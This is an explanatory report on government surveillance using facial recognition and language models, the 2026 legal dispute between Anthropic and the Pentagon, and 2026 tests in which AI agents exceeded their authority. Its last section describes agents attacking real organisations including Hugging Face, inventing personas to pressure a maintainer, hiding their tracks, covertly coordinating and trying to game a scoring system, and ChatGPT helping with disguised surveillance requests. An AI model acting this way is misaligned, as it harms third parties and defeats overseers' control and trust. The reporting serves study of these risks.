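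The software can raise few false alerts and still miss people on the watchlist. When University of Cambridge researchers sent volunteers past the cameras in Essex, the system identified only about half of those on the watchlist, according to Roch Valley Radio's *Essex Police pauses use of live facial recognition cameras*. Police in Sussex called their system 100% accurate because all 61 of its alerts were correct, according to Biometric Update's *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop*, but that figure doesn't count any wanted people the cameras missed. The true rate of false alerts could still be nearly 5%, because 61 alerts are too few to rule that out.

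Suppliers exaggerate too. The Israeli company Corsight, which supplied Essex Police, claimed its algorithm was about the least biased available. Computer Weekly's *Essex Police halts live facial recognition over bias and accuracy risks* says the US institute that tests such software had no information to support the claim. The Cambridge test found that the system was significantly more likely to recognise black people on the watchlist than other people on it, while a test by the National Physical Laboratory, a British government laboratory, found no significant difference. Essex Police suspended its deployments and later said it was ready to resume them.

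The worst known mistakes in Britain and the United States mostly come from facial recognition searches of recorded images. In January 2026 British police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a software engineer, after such a search wrongly linked him to a burglary in a city he didn't live in. Officers who compared the images themselves made the same mistake, and police held him for nearly ten hours. In 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his family for a theft he hadn't committed and held him for about 30 hours. By January 2025 the Washington Post had found at least eight wrongful arrests of this kind in the United States. The true number is probably higher, because police often don't tell defendants that they used the software.

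A person wrongly flagged by a live facial recognition system can usually clear up the mistake on the spot, though the stop may be frightening. In 2024, London police stopped Shaun Thompson, a community worker, after the software mistook him for his brother. They threatened to arrest him when he refused to give fingerprints.

### What language models have added

There is less public evidence of governments using language models for surveillance than of them using cameras, partly because this surveillance happens on computers, where the public is less likely to see it than in the street.

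In February 2025 OpenAI banned accounts whose users had asked ChatGPT to edit code and write sales material for a social-media monitoring tool. The users said the tool would search Western platforms for discussion of protests about human rights in China and send reports to Chinese embassies and intelligence agents. OpenAI could not confirm that the tool did this, and it seemed to run on other models, including a version of Meta's open-weight Llama. In October 2025 OpenAI reported banning another account, whose user wanted help planning a system that would compare travel bookings with police records to warn of Uyghurs' movements. OpenAI could not tell whether anyone had built it.

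In February 2026 OpenAI described a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who had asked ChatGPT to polish reports on campaigns against critics abroad. According to the reports, the campaigns involved hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts, so they still seem to need many people. Banning the ChatGPT accounts exposed the work but probably didn't stop it, since the users could switch to an open-weight model.

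Censorship provides clearer evidence of a new capability. In March 2025, TechCrunch described a leaked Chinese data set with 133,000 examples of content for a language model to screen. The examples included complaints about corrupt police and rural poverty that a list of banned words would often miss. TechCrunch couldn't establish who had built the system or how well it worked.

Intelligence agencies in democracies are even harder to study. Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, published in November 2026, found signs that they use AI to sort large collections of data, analyse sentiment, map relationships and predict movements. The group, which campaigns for privacy, relied on leaks, procurement notices and officials' speeches, and often qualified its findings with words such as "appear" and "likely". In 2024 the heads of the CIA and its British counterpart, MI6, said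 their agencies used AI to summarise material and find important details in it. Intelligence chiefs have reasons both to hide what their agencies can do and to boast about it, so their speeches are weak evidence of how well the tools work. Privacy International's claims about the law are better supported, because it can read the British rules that exempt the agencies.

The closest public example of the mass spying that Schneier expects comes from Israel. In August 2025 the Guardian and its partners reported that Unit 8200, an intelligence unit, had stored recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud servers. Microsoft investigated and cut off the unit's access to some services the next month. The reports are stronger evidence that the unit could collect and search calls on that scale than that it understood most of them.

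### How much still depends on people

In *The Sentinel State* (2024), the political scientist Minxin Pei argues that Chinese surveillance depends more on organisation than on technology. He estimates that China has between 60,000 and 100,000 political police officers. Even the higher figure is only one officer for every 14,000 people, while the Stasi had one full-time employee for every 176 East Germans. China manages with so few because the Communist Party can also call on ordinary police, neighbourhood committees, employers, universities and informants.

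Pei estimates from local records that roughly 1% of the population act as informants, although many report little. That share is close to East Germany's one in 85. He also describes long-standing programmes in which police monitor selected people, such as former prisoners and known activists. The party built much of this system before it added modern cameras.

Pei infers that other dictatorships can't copy the Chinese system just by buying the equipment, because they lack a party with members in nearly every workplace and neighbourhood. His argument is persuasive for the period he covers, but most of his evidence predates capable language models, which could take over some of the informants' work. They would replace informants who report what people write online more easily than a neighbour who notices that visitors keep arriving after dark.

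American agencies also need human analysts. ICE plans to spend about $100 million to place 142 intelligence analysts around the country, according to Banner & Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk* (2026). A former ICE official said field offices were "drowning in leads and data". Cheap data collection has increased the demand for analysts, though that demand may fall once AI can do more of their work.

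Data also often stay in separate systems. In Xinjiang, officers looking for someone who had disappeared from the records could select "has left Xinjiang" as an explanation. Human Rights Watch points out that this option would be unnecessary if their platform had access to records from the rest of China. The gaps may have closed since 2017, but they suggest that even a determined government found it hard to connect its databases.

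### Where the law makes a difference

London and Moscow have both used facial recognition on crowds, with very different results. By 2022, Moscow's police had used the metro's facial recognition system to detain 141 people over protests, and had arrested some former protesters before public holidays, when no protest had begun. Russian law exempts the security services and police from its restrictions on biometric data. London's policy requires senior officers to consider whether a deployment would discourage lawful protest, and courts can review that policy.

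Legal challenges have changed how British police use facial recognition but haven't stopped it. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled against South Wales Police because its policy gave officers too much freedom to decide whom to look for and where. London later adopted more detailed rules. Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, challenged those rules in *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026) and lost. The High Court held that the policy limited officers' discretion enough to satisfy human rights law. It did not decide whether the technology works, and the claimants hadn't argued that its use was disproportionate. The six-system comparison's criticism of operators' discretion rests mainly on a 2019 review, so it is partly out of date for London.

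Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned police from using live biometric identification in public places, except to find certain victims and missing people, prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or locate suspects in listed serious crimes. A member state has to pass its own law before its police can use the exceptions, and a judge or independent authority must approve each use. In an emergency, police can start without approval but must request it within 24 hours. The Act would prohibit scanning a shopping street for wanted shoplifters, which is legal in Britain.

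The Act has large gaps, however. Its rules are looser for searches of recorded footage, and it doesn't cover AI that governments use solely for national security. A government may also test its limits. In March 2025 Hungary's parliament banned Pride marches and allowed police to identify participants with facial recognition. Large crowds marched in Budapest that June anyway, and the police later said they wouldn't fine the marchers.

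In the United States, the biggest gap in legal protection concerns data that companies sell. The Supreme Court ruled in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) that police generally need a warrant to make a phone company hand over a week or more of a customer's location records. Federal agencies have said the ruling doesn't apply when they buy similar data. In April 2024, the House of Representatives passed a bill to end the practice, but the Senate never voted on it. Anthropic's refusal to let the Pentagon use its AI for domestic mass surveillance matters partly because of this gap.

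ICE continues to buy surveillance data from private companies. Biometric Update's *ICE commits more than $21M to Thomson Reuters intelligence and surveillance services* describes a five-year agreement worth up to $125 million, for which ICE had sought vehicle location histories, advertising data, social media activity and financial information. At the end of November 2026, ICE also extended its nationwide access to commercial licence-plate data. Even if a city cancels its own cameras, federal agents can still buy sightings that private companies collected on its streets.

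Courts and cities have stopped or restricted several surveillance systems. In 2021 a federal appeals court ruled against Baltimore's use of aircraft to record movements across most of the city. In 2023 Germany's Constitutional Court struck down rules in two states because they gave police too much freedom to analyse combined databases. Police in Hesse, one of the two states, used Palantir's software for this analysis. San Francisco banned its police from using facial recognition in 2019, and Austin let its Flock contract expire in 2025 after residents objected. Detroit's 2024 settlement with Williams prohibits arrests based on a facial recognition match alone. In October 2026 a federal judge blocked the Justice Department from running state voter rolls through a DHS citizenship database, and the department asked her to suspend the ruling while it appealed.

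Britain has no law written specifically for police facial recognition, but the government plans to introduce one. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), published on 4 November, promised specific powers and duties for the police and an independent oversight body. Police would need grounds to believe that wanted people might be in an area before deploying cameras there, and the new body could seek a court order against a force that broke the rules.

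The same government is also expanding the technology. In January 2026 it announced that it would increase the number of facial recognition vans from 10 to 50. Shabana Mahmood, the home secretary, has said that her vision for part of the criminal justice system was "that the eyes of the state can be on you at all times", and compared it to Bentham's panopticon. On the day the government promised the new safeguards, the Guardian reported government plans to use live facial recognition for general immigration enforcement, possibly including breaches that aren't crimes. IBTimes UK's *UK Home Office Plans Facial Recognition Rollout To Target Unlawful Re-Entry* (2026) reports that earlier trials at the port of Holyhead recorded 10,264 faces and produced two positive alerts.

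## The Anthropic and Pentagon dispute of 2026

American law lets federal agencies buy much of the data they would otherwise need a warrant to obtain. This is one reason Anthropic refused to let the US Department of Defense use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans. The department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, responded by trying to cut the company off from all military business. Two federal courts have since reached opposite results on whether it could do so.

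### From a contract to an ultimatum

*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest public account of the dispute and sets out the facts that neither side contested. Defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through other companies' platforms. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million.

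Throughout this period the Pentagon accepted a usage policy. By January 2026 the policy allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. It had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a person deciding that they should. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic couldn't see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do and had no technical way to enforce the policy.

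In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. Amodei spent three months exchanging drafts with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, and repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

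Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but he gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a finding that bars a supplier's products from certain government contracts on security grounds. Or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. That law, which dates from the Korean War, lets the president make companies give priority to government orders. It is unclear whether it could make a company drop a usage policy or retrain a model, and the government didn't try.

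Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. He wrote that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted.

### The ban

On 27 February, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, allowing six months for agencies such as the Pentagon to phase it out. He gave the order in a social media post that called the company's staff "Leftwing nut jobs". Hegseth followed with a post accusing Anthropic of "arrogance and betrayal". He directed his department to designate the company a supply chain risk and forbade anyone who does business with the military to conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Taken literally, the ban would have prevented even a firm that supplied food to an army base from paying for Claude to do its accounts.

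Hegseth signed the formal designation afterwards, on 3 March, relying on a four-page memo that Michael had written the day before. The letter reached Anthropic on 4 March. Michael was still negotiating that day and told Amodei by email, "I think we are very close here." No deal followed, and on 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from all its systems within 180 days.

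### What other companies accepted

Hegseth had told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other suppliers. OpenAI had won an agreement in June 2025 with the same $200 million ceiling as Anthropic's, and Google and xAI had won theirs in July. Shortly before the deadline, xAI reportedly accepted the "all lawful use" standard for classified work.

OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified work within hours of the ban. It allowed use for "all lawful purposes" but published red lines against mass domestic surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons. After criticism, it added wording saying the Pentagon would not intentionally use its systems for domestic surveillance of Americans. In an internal memo that later leaked, Amodei called the safeguards in OpenAI's deal "safety theater".

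If OpenAI's red lines bind the Pentagon as firmly as Anthropic's did, the Pentagon accepted from OpenAI roughly what it had punished Anthropic for requesting. But the red lines may only restate existing law, and would then protect nobody in the situations that worried Anthropic. Outsiders can't easily tell which is true without the full contract.

### The Pentagon's case

The Pentagon argues that elected leaders and the officials they appoint should decide how the country fights. Voters can remove a president who misuses a weapon, but not Amodei. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the appeals court in Washington. Its lawyer, Joel Thayer, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he objects to a company becoming embedded in military systems "while reserving a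 private veto over lawful operations".

The Pentagon feared that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Michael testified that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had expected the Pentagon to call them in real time if it needed an exception to a red line. A commander under missile attack can't wait for a company's approval. Musk's refusal to extend Starlink coverage to Crimea had already shown that a supplier's judgement can affect a battle.

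Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. By this account, the Pentagon was defending the principle that a supplier shouldn't interpret the law for its customer.

This is a strong argument for buying from another supplier, which Anthropic had offered to make easy, but a poor one for stopping a military contractor from using Claude in unrelated work. The government conceded in court that Hegseth had no legal authority for that part of his order.

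### Anthropic's case

Anthropic's first argument is that a promise of "lawful" use offers little protection against surveillance that the law doesn't cover. It told the Pentagon that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that "existing law was not written to address". A model could combine location histories, purchases and online posts into a file on each person, possibly without breaking any law.

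Anthropic argued that Claude wasn't yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake might cause. Amodei wrote that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. These are a supplier's claims about the limits of its product, which it presumably knows better than the buyer does. They are less helpful to people outside the United States, since Anthropic's surveillance restriction covered only Americans.

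The second argument is that the government punished Anthropic for speaking. The best evidence is Michael's memo, in which he wrote that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". The timing is weaker evidence, because in his public statement the day before the ban, Amodei both criticised the Pentagon's terms and rejected them, and the date doesn't show which of the two provoked the ban.

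Anthropic can also point to the government's behaviour. In a single meeting, Hegseth threatened to declare Claude essential to national security and to declare Anthropic a danger to it. According to news reports cited in Judge Lin's order, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, began deploying Anthropic's new Mythos model in April. A government would probably not give such access to a company it expected to commit sabotage, although it could reasonably want a model for finding flaws in software and still not trust it in a weapon.

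### Why two courts disagreed

Hegseth had used two laws. One, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, began as part of the defence authorisation act for 2011 and covers the military's national security systems. The other, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Hickey (2026) explains in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* that a company has 60 days to contest an exclusion under the 2018 act by petitioning the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. Anthropic therefore filed two cases on 9 March.

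| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Feared conduct | To "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a system | To "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| Early decision | Blocked the ban on 26 March | Refused to suspend the designation on 8 April |
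| Final decision | For Anthropic, 27 August | For the Pentagon, 2–1, 25 September |
| Finding on free speech | The government retaliated | The government acted over a contract |

In California, Judge Lin held that the older law is aimed at covert acts, such as hiding malicious code in a chip. Anthropic had stated its terms openly, so it didn't fit the definition. Michael warned in his memo that Anthropic could disable Claude in the middle of a military operation, but he didn't explain how. Anthropic gave undisputed evidence that it can't access a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and that the Pentagon tests each new version before using it. By the summer, the government had dropped most of this technical claim and relied on its lack of trust in the company.

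Lin also found that Hegseth had not followed the procedure the law required. He had to determine that no less drastic measure was available and tell Congress which ones he had considered. He used standard wording to assert that none was available, and his six identical letters to Congress did not say which ones he had considered. She ruled that the government had violated Anthropic's right to free speech and its right to respond before losing its eligibility for federal work. She rejected only the company's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. Her ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

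The D.C. Circuit applied the broader definition. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that "manipulate" doesn't require a bad motive. In the majority's view, Anthropic manipulates the product's design by training Claude to decline certain tasks. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges had "no reason to doubt" that Anthropic's intentions were noble, but held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

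The courts' readings of the two definitions are compatible, since the D.C. Circuit majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the older law. But the courts disagree about why the government acted. The D.C. Circuit pointed out that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without retaliation, and that the Pentagon kept negotiating after Amodei published his views. It concluded that the Pentagon removed Claude because the company had refused a contract term. Lin thought the insults, the references to the press and the breadth of the ban made sense only as a public punishment.

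The D.C. Circuit and Lin also weighed two incidents differently. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. An Anthropic executive also questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. The D.C. Circuit treated these incidents as reasonable grounds for worry. In Lin's account, the health researchers were using the ordinary commercial model, Anthropic fixed the problem, and Amodei had told the Pentagon before the ban that he had no objection to the operation.

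The majority was right that a company that can't alter an installed model can still shape the next one, and that no set of tests will reveal every situation in which a model might refuse. At the May hearing, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But these concerns apply to every AI supplier, and the government conceded to Lin that Claude is no riskier than other models of its kind. All the leading developers train their models to refuse some requests, so on the majority's reading the Pentagon could probably designate any of them.

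### The dissent and the request for a rehearing

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She argued that "otherwise manipulate" ends a list of hostile acts and should mean something similar. A rule against bringing "knives, guns or other items" into a courtroom presumably doesn't cover sandwiches. She warned that the majority's reading would let the government label any contractor that enforced lawful restrictions in good faith. National Law Review gives the example of a software company that can cut off customers who don't pay, because that ability could "deny" the government access to its product.

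The majority also decided that Anthropic could respond to the designation after it took effect. The Pentagon reconsidered its decision and reaffirmed it on 3 June, according to *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation* (Foretek, 2026).

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to hear the case again, either before the same three judges or before the full court. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the company argues that the majority turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that reaches nearly every contractor, and that it excused Hegseth from the law's requirements for notice and response. Anthropic also argues that the ruling conflicts with the court's earlier decisions on due process and that the majority ignored direct evidence of retaliation.

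The government replied on 18 November that the case raises no legal question broad enough to need the full court, according to Foretek (2026) in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. The full court has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small basis for a prediction, but the other judges could adopt the argument in Henderson's dissent.

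For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it. Other federal agencies can use Claude, and contractors can use it in work unrelated to the Pentagon. According to Steptoe, by mid-October the Pentagon hadn't posted the formal exclusion order it needs to apply the ban broadly.

### Who had power over whom

The dispute only partly supports the weak-state claim that a company can limit a state. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over the military, and Anthropic kept refusing the government even after a direct threat. But the claim also requires that the government can't get the capability elsewhere. Anthropic could only turn down a contract that other companies wanted, and the Pentagon had a replacement within hours. Anthropic also had less practical control than Musk had over Starlink, because it couldn't switch Claude off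 or see how the Pentagon used it.

The evidence that the state disciplined the company is stronger. Within days, agencies from the Treasury to NASA began removing Claude, and over a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about working with it. Anthropic estimated that the full ban would cost it between half and all of its revenue from defence-related clients, and several billion dollars of its total 2026 revenue. A government can put this kind of pressure on a company without passing a law or seizing a data centre, which makes it easier to use than most of the powers discussed earlier.

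Yet the punishment didn't make Anthropic drop either restriction, and the D.C. Circuit noted that the company's valuation had reportedly risen above $900 billion since the ban. Lin thought later growth proved little, because her order had blocked most of the ban by then. Anthropic's survival therefore depended partly on her order, and also on how much the government wanted its product. Ten days after Anthropic announced Mythos, White House officials were discussing with Amodei how they might work together.

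The effect on other companies may matter more. Industry groups told Lin that their members feared similar treatment, though one would expect them to say so in a brief. But employees of OpenAI and Google supported Anthropic in a personal capacity, as did 149 former judges and the Foundation for American Innovation, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Nobody can count how often companies have quietly dropped a restriction to avoid a fight, because those decisions don't appear in court records.

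The D.C. Circuit's reading also affects a proposed safeguard against coups. Davidson and his co-authors want developers to train military AI to refuse illegal orders. If that training leads a model to refuse an order the Pentagon considers legal, the majority's reasoning would seem to let the Pentagon exclude the developer. The exclusion might be justified if the order were in fact legal. But a president planning a coup would also insist that his orders were legal, and a court would hear the dispute only after the Pentagon had begun to replace the model with a more obedient one.

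### Contracts in place of law

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supported Anthropic in court but argued that Americans' privacy shouldn't depend on what a few powerful people in companies and government agree to. On this reading, the important failure is that Congress left the limits of AI surveillance to a procurement negotiation.

A contract binds only the company that signs it, so the Pentagon can escape a restriction on how it uses AI by changing supplier. The company can also drop the restriction after a change of leadership or a bad year. If the Pentagon uses an open-weight model, there may be no supplier to object. A law that required a warrant before agencies bought or combined Americans' data would apply whichever model they used.

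Legislation would also meet much of the Pentagon's objection, because elected politicians rather than a company would set the limit. "All lawful uses" would then exclude the surveillance that worries Anthropic, though the Pentagon could still complain that the law was too strict. Congress has so far failed to close the gap on purchased data, and a majority that trusts the current president may see little reason to constrain him. Until Congress acts, a company's refusal is one of the few obstacles to such surveillance. That makes the refusal valuable, but it would be better not to have to rely on it.

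### Europe's powers and the White House accord

The European Union has more orderly powers over AI companies. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Developers must document their models and respect copyright, and those with the most capable models must also assess and reduce serious risks. The Commission can demand information, test a model, and restrict its availability in the European market or withdraw it entirely. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

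The Commission has to hear a company before fining it, and the company can appeal to the EU's Court of Justice. Anthropic got no such hearing in February. But the Commission's powers wouldn't have settled the Pentagon dispute, because the Act exempts AI systems used exclusively for defence or national security. A European defence ministry that wanted "all lawful uses" would also have to negotiate with its supplier. The Commission's threat to withdraw a model also depends on how much the company values the European market, since it could choose to leave.

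The US government has taken a softer approach to the general conduct of AI companies. On 29 September, four days after losing in the D.C. Circuit, Anthropic joined Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI in signing an accord with Trump. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding". His administration had spent most of the year defending its right to exclude Anthropic from military work as a security risk.

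In 2026 the US government claimed sweeping power over AI companies as a customer but very little as a regulator. This arrangement is odd because a company that sells nothing to the government is largely free of both powers. It also gives officials a reason to use procurement law for purposes that Congress didn't intend.

### What one dispute can show

The dispute shows that AI companies don't always give governments what they ask for, and that governments have ways to hurt them. A single case can't show how often either happens. The public knows about this one because an unusual company, founded with safety as its purpose, refused openly and could afford to sue. Other suppliers accepted the Pentagon's terms with much less publicity.

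The result also depended on American institutions. Anthropic could publish its objections, and a judge blocked most of the ban within a month. In China, where the Communist Party commands the technology companies, a developer in Anthropic's position would probably have complied, and outsiders might never have heard of the request. In a small country that relies on foreign models, the government would have had less leverage over the company.

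The Pentagon wanted a contract that didn't forbid mass surveillance. This is compatible both with Parnell's denial and with a wish to keep the option open, so the dispute also doesn't show that the Pentagon was planning such surveillance.

Most importantly, the Pentagon could replace Claude. It gave itself six months, and several companies with comparable models wanted the work. A government facing the same refusal from the only company with a decisive capability would have a much harder choice between accepting the company's terms and taking the model by force.

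## Tests and incidents in which AI agents exceeded their authority

In the summer of 2026, several AI models did things that nobody had ordered and that their operators would have forbidden. Most of these incidents happened while companies or governments were testing how well AI agents could hack. The Pentagon feared the opposite problem, that a model would refuse an order in the middle of an operation.

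### Asking ChatGPT for help with surveillance

An AI system can also comply with requests it should refuse. In *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?*, Hussain (2026) put 110 surveillance requests to the free, logged-out version of ChatGPT. Half were plain requests, such as where to place cameras to cover a city, and half disguised their purpose, for example as fiction. ChatGPT gave substantive help with 33 of the 55 plain requests and 40 of the 55 disguised ones.

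| Kind of request | Number | Share that got substantive help |
|---|---|---|
| Combining several kinds of surveillance | 12 | 92% |
| Planning cameras, sensors and other infrastructure | 15 | 80% |
| Profiling or locating a person | 17 | 71% |
| Inferring private facts, such as health or politics | 16 | 69% |
| Writing surveillance software | 17 | 65% |
| Automated monitoring with little human review | 15 | 53% |
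| Disinformation and censorship | 18 | 44% |

Some refusals were only nominal. When asked about suppressing protests, ChatGPT declined to help identify dissidents but then described how a government would combine cameras, phone records and social media to find the organisers.

These percentages don't show how often ChatGPT helps with surveillance requests in general, because the study developed its requests partly by trying out what worked. One person scored the answers, although two AI models given the same job agreed with that person 85% to 96% of the time. Many of the requests also have innocent uses. A company's request for software that recognises faces on 500 cameras would look the same whether it was for an airport or a secret police force.

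Much of the advice is available in manuals and online forums, and the study didn't compare ChatGPT with a web search. Hussain argues that the help would matter most to people with little skill or to states with few engineers. That seems right, but surveillance in Xinjiang depended less on clever engineering than on thousands of officials and records on the whole population, which a chatbot can't supply.

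### The British tests

In July 2026 AISI, the British government's AI testing institute, set agents a hacking challenge on a simulated network. It gave them internet access and turned off the developers' misuse filters to measure the models' full capabilities. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, it ran the challenge 122 times with seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations.

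Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. These figures are poor estimates of how often each model misbehaves, because the runs affected one another. For example, one agent left public messages offering to collaborate, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project. It invented several people to press the maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

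The activity began on 25 July, but nobody was watching the test as it ran. AISI noticed the activity on 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged unusual outgoing traffic, and staff ended every run within about an hour.

AISI thinks the agents were only trying to complete the challenge. AISI hadn't told them to leave outsiders alone, and a mistake in some runs led agents to believe that no permitted solution existed. But some agents behaved the same way with correct instructions. AISI can't say whether the agents thought the people they contacted were real or part of the exercise.

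The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that some commentators suspected the incident was a stunt to show off the developers' models. That is hard to believe, because a government institute found the incident in its own tests and looked careless as a result.

AISI later tested an early version of GPT-6 Astra in a full simulation, again with OpenAI's filters off. The Next Web reported in September that Astra completed an unrequested attack of this general kind in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Yet OpenAI says that Astra is significantly less likely than Sol to take unauthorised or destructive actions in realistic office and browsing tasks. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, by the security company Socket, gives figures from one such simulation, in which Astra received 34 serious flags in 54,218 tasks, compared with 73 for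 Sol.

Both findings can be true, because a model may behave better in ordinary work and worse when it has a hard hacking task and no filters. In the simulation of ordinary work, there was about one serious flag in every 1,600 tasks. If real use resembled the simulation, a business that gave Astra a million tasks a year would get more than 600 serious flags.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The largest incident took place at OpenAI during an early July test of how well two models could exploit software flaws. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each of which was supposed to work alone.

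Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, later spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' records. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that about 1,200 agents found a way to leave messages for one another. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

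The agents exploited flaws in Hugging Face's systems and used login credentials they had found exposed on the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran code on 41 of the company's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report.

Hugging Face cut off the intruders on 13 July and disclosed the attack on 16 July. It had reported the break-in to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data were safe. On 20 July, OpenAI found the first evidence that its agents were involved, and it told the public the next day.

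OpenAI had already had several warnings, as its report acknowledges.

| Date | Warning | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | A team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents with internet access they weren't allowed | Agents continued to leave one another messages |
| 27 June | Monitoring detected agents probing the research network | Staff traced this to a test and advised that it didn't need to stop |
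| 4–5 July | Agents overloaded a shared software service, and investigators found that it had been compromised | OpenAI took the service offline, made fixes and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 19 July | Monitoring detected unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI stopped the tests and traced the Hugging Face attack to its agents |

Management failed as much as the technology did. The people in charge of incident response didn't understand the significance of the message board in early July. If staff had stopped the tests on 27 June and investigated properly, the attack might never have happened.

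### What the agents were after

Some of the test's tasks (30% to 40%, its developers estimate) were impossible because the flaw an agent was supposed to exploit didn't allow the attack. Agents given an impossible task started looking for ways to cheat the scoring.

Within hours the agents had worked out how to generate the right answers without doing the tasks. But they wrongly believed that an automated grader would read their records and disqualify them for cheating. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this grader worked. OpenAI wasn't using one, so the agents could have got a perfect score by submitting the answers they already had.

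Wijk and colleagues had an AI system classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack at its peak. It found that 97 showed interest in the scoring system and 66 showed a broader interest in gaining credentials or shared infrastructure. The latter is roughly what the theory of power-seeking would predict, since such access is useful for many goals.

The investigation found that agents often wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Earlier accounts had suggested that the agents hardly understood what they were doing. Fortune (2026) quoted a Hugging Face employee who said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously.

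A few agents showed restraint. One refused to take part because the activity was malicious, and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to data. But in about 1,300 transcripts, the investigators found at most six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried.

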